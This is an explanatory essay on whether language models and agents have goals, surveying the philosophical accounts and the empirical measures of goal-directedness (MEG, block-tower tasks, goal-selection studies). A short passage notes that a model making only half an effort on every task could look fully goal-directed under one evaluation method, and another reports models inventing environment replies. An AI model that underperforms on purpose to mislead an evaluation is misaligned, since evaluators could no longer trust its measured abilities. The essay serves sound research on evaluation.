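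*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system is an agent only relative to a *frame*, a set of choices about where the system ends, which causes to consider, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting.

The table applies each account to three machines.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: does assuming a goal help us predict it? | Hardly, because its switching rule predicts it just as well | Yes, "it is trying to win" is far easier to use than its code | Often, but less when it loops or loses track |
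| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde: does it have a boundary, act and have its own norms? | Its owner sets the norm | Its programmers set the norm, and losing does it no harm | Users and developers set the norms, and its boundary is unclear |
| Butlin: did it learn from reward? | No | Only if it learned by playing, as AlphaZero did | Yes after reinforcement learning, no after pretraining alone |
| Abel and colleagues: what does the answer depend on? | Whether holding 20 °C counts as a goal | Whether a new move in a new position counts as adapting | Whether the system includes the harness |

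The requirement that a system have its own norms is the hardest for a machine to meet. It reflects the stake that living things have in what they do. But a locksmith who opens a door for a client is pursuing a goal, and the skill doesn't depend on wanting to get into the house. We can therefore test whether a system explores towards a goal without first settling whose goal it is.

Abel and colleagues support their claim by showing that any behaviour can easily be read as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C seems to have that temperature as its goal, and a rock rolling downhill seems to have the goal of reaching the bottom. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone can never show which reward a system is pursuing. An observer also needs some principle for telling meaningful goals from empty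 ones.

Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. Saying that a rock wants to reach the bottom adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity, so Dennett's test gives a reason to reject that frame. They mention this kind of principle as a way to select frames. They also acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim.

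The idea is still useful for language models. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, so we can't clearly say whether Astra has agency until we specify which software is part of the system.

### Is predicting text a goal?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in an interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025) that next-token prediction is not a goal because it doesn't change the world. The tokens arrive regardless of what the model predicts. He added that a language model in use gets no feedback on what it should have said, so it has nothing to learn from and an unexpected reply won't change it.

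Patel answers that a model working on a mathematics problem often notices that its approach is wrong and starts again with another. He also argues that a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepts that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considers mathematics a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, whereas it has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

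A system can pursue a goal that isn't part of its training objective, although Sutton is right about pretraining. Lee and colleagues' Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned only to predict, yet it looked for the best of several slot machines. That goal came from the training data, in which every example included the best action.

His reply about mathematics is also somewhat weaker now. ARC-AGI-3 required Astra to learn the consequences of its actions by trying them, and it did, though the games were short simulations far simpler than the physical world.

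In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton's main objection is a different one, that a language model's weights never change while people use it. Javed, who founded a company with him, grants that new context changes the model's state and so its next prediction, but argues that this isn't enough. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk, then learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

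A context window is unlikely to hold anything like that. Javed's example is a good reason to think that current agents can't adapt to every change, but a weaker reason to deny that they have goals. A person with severe amnesia, who forms no lasting memories, can still look for their glasses and stop when they find them.

### Playing a character who has goals

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the *simulator*, the model together with the software that draws its tokens, from the characters it produces. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals if the model plays it convincingly. In their view, the simulator has no goals that it pursues through its characters, and when a chatbot acts, it does not act on its own behalf.

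They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and answers every question about that object. A chatbot may never settle on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

A tester could examine an agent's goals in the same way, by saving a run halfway through and continuing it 50 times. If most continuations carry on with the same plan, the first half of the run had committed the agent to it. If the plans diverge, the apparent plan was only one of many possible continuations.

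People who think that training on outcomes supplies goals can answer that reinforcement learning makes successful behavior more probable, whether or not it resembles the behavior of anyone in the training text. Someone who holds the role-play view can reply that this training only changes which character the model usually plays. But if the model plays the same determined character in nearly every task and that character gets results, it makes little practical difference whether the model is playing a goal-seeker or is one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* comes close to conceding this when it acknowledges that the distinction starts to look moot once a chatbot can send emails.

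Sutton could still object that the reward stops when training ends, so a deployed model has only the habits it learned from that reward. A habit and a goal can produce identical behaviour while the environment stays the same, so telling them apart requires changing the environment.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

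In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. Either change reverses the two figures. A mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left once it knows about the change. A mouse with a habit of turning right will not.

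A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They also count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

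A language model with fixed weights can be an exception, because it can adapt in context. The bandit experiments of Austin and colleagues come close to the test Kenton and colleagues describe. When they named the worst field "Productive Grassland", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as before, while OLMo 3.1 behaved as if it were following the usual meaning of the words.

OLMo may instead have failed because it never tried the other options and so didn't find out about the change. The definition covers only systems that know about the change, so poor exploration can look like a lack of goals. To separate the two, a tester could force the agent to try every option once and then see what it chooses. If it still prefers the grassland, not knowing about the change can't be the reason.

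This test also cannot show where a goal came from, because a system that adapts to carry out an instruction passes as easily as one that adapts to pursue a goal it chose itself.

### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea with a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. By this measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues a goal helps us predict its actions.

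To calculate it, they need a prediction of how an imperfect pursuer of the goal would act. They use a policy that prefers better actions with a strength β. At β = 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. At each level of success it makes no further assumptions about the behaviour, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. For one set of decisions and one goal, the measure is

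MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln p_β(a) − ln(1/k) ) ].

Here a is the action the system took, p_β(a) is the probability the policy gave that action, and k is the number of actions available. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The formula compares the best prediction that assumes the goal with a prediction that assumes pure chance.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting policy has β = 0.69 and also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is

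0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for chance. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because cheese explains its behaviour just as well.

The maximum MEG score rises with the number of decisions. An agent that makes the only correct choice at every link of a 20-link chain scores 20 × 0.693, or about 13.9. This is the natural logarithm of 1,048,576, the average number of attempts a random agent would need to complete the chain. MEG therefore measures how unlikely the behaviour would be by chance.

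Easy tasks therefore provide little evidence of agency. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, a perfect agent's goal-directedness score fell, because more policies would have succeeded. The score stayed higher when the method searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal covering only those squares predicted its route better than its actual goal did. This means a high score can come with a wrong description of the agent's goal.

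Before doing the calculation, a tester also has to decide what the goal could be about. If the candidates include the system's own output, every predictable system gets the maximum score, because the goal "write exactly this" perfectly explains whatever a model writes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. To distinguish agency from fluency, a tester has to score the effects of the text, such as the rooms an agent reaches or the tests its code passes.

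Means and ends are also hard to separate. The proof by MacDermott and colleagues implies that if an agent can affect next week only through what is true tomorrow, it will score as at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. An observer who sees an agent collecting keys therefore can't tell from the score whether it wants the keys or what is behind the doors they open.

### Does a model use the abilities it has?

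A model may fail at a task because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't apply a skill that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure the latter. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, so even a weak model can score 1. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than chance.

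The tasks involve blocks 5 to 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.4 cm for the average of four.

Everitt and colleagues first ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 times which tower the model would build if it made errors of that size in the full task. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair is 17 cm. Suppose the simulated towers average 16.8 cm and the model's real towers average 16.2 cm. The model's score is its real gain over a random pair divided by the simulated gain, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67.

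Three further tasks test other abilities:

- *Cognitive effort.* The model learns the heights and has to split the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible. With five blocks, there are only 15 ways to do it.
- *Plan and execute.* It also has to build the towers, while one action in five turns into a random one and one status report in five comes with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
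- *Combined.* It has to do all this after measuring the blocks itself.

The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task at each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. On the tasks that required measuring, the data can't rule out that these two made full use of their abilities.

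The models fell short most clearly in gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 cm, although no block was that tall. It stated the right strategy, writing that it should probably measure again, but then built its towers without doing so.

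Long conversations don't explain most of this shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when they were led through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to organise the task themselves. The score also measures something other than skill. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was its only job, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose which towers to build.

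Two results bear on the role-play view. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, and telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers but left them well short of what its abilities allowed. If the model were playing whatever character the prompt suggested, a prompt for a keen character would probably have helped more. The prompting result is weak evidence, because the experiment used one model and one task, and training could have given that model a strong default character.

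The method can miss a model that makes half an effort on everything. It infers a model's abilities from its performance on the small tasks, so such a model will seem less able than it is and could still score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, which is plausible but not guaranteed. They also left out runs that a model failed to finish, and those may include some of the clearest cases of a model losing track of its goal.

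A low score also has several possible causes. For example, developers may have trained the model to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with taking extra measurements. The model would then be balancing the user's goal against one from its training.

All eight models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the block tests on 2026 models. The study also excluded reasoning models, because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is the closest later work, and it tests how one agent responds to changes in its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, as mirroring a maze would, and with goals that required an intermediate step. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected its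 behaviour, which would be expected if it partly followed surface resemblance instead of purely pursuing the goal.

The same work also uses probes to look for information about the goal in the model's internal activity, before and after it reasons. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) intervenes inside a model and checks whether the text that follows fits the sub-goal the researchers were aiming for. Such experiments can show whether a goal inside the model helps to cause its behaviour, which observation from outside cannot establish.

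### Goals of its own

Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursue goals that a prompt gives them. A system could do that perfectly and still lack norms of its own, which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require for agency. Researchers can learn about such norms only by letting the system choose.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and Perszyk, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a task from cognitive science in which participants choose which goals to pursue while they learn. People explored gradually, learned to achieve their goals and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly. Different runs of the same model hardly varied.

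The similarity between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run uses the same weights, whereas no two people have the same brain. Giving the models a persona or having them reason step by step made their choices only slightly more like people's. So changing the character did not easily change the goals, which again counts slightly against the role-play view.

Sticking with one solution also resembles the early commitment that models show in tasks with a fixed goal. The models may have had no preferences among the goals, or they may have stopped looking once something worked. A tester could try to separate these explanations by waiting until a system has repeatedly pursued some goal without being told to, then offering it a small reward for doing something else and raising the reward step by step. An indifferent system would switch at the first offer, while one with a preference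 would need a larger reward. The size of the reward at which it switches would measure how strong the preference is, but not whether it came from pretraining, later training or the wording of the task.
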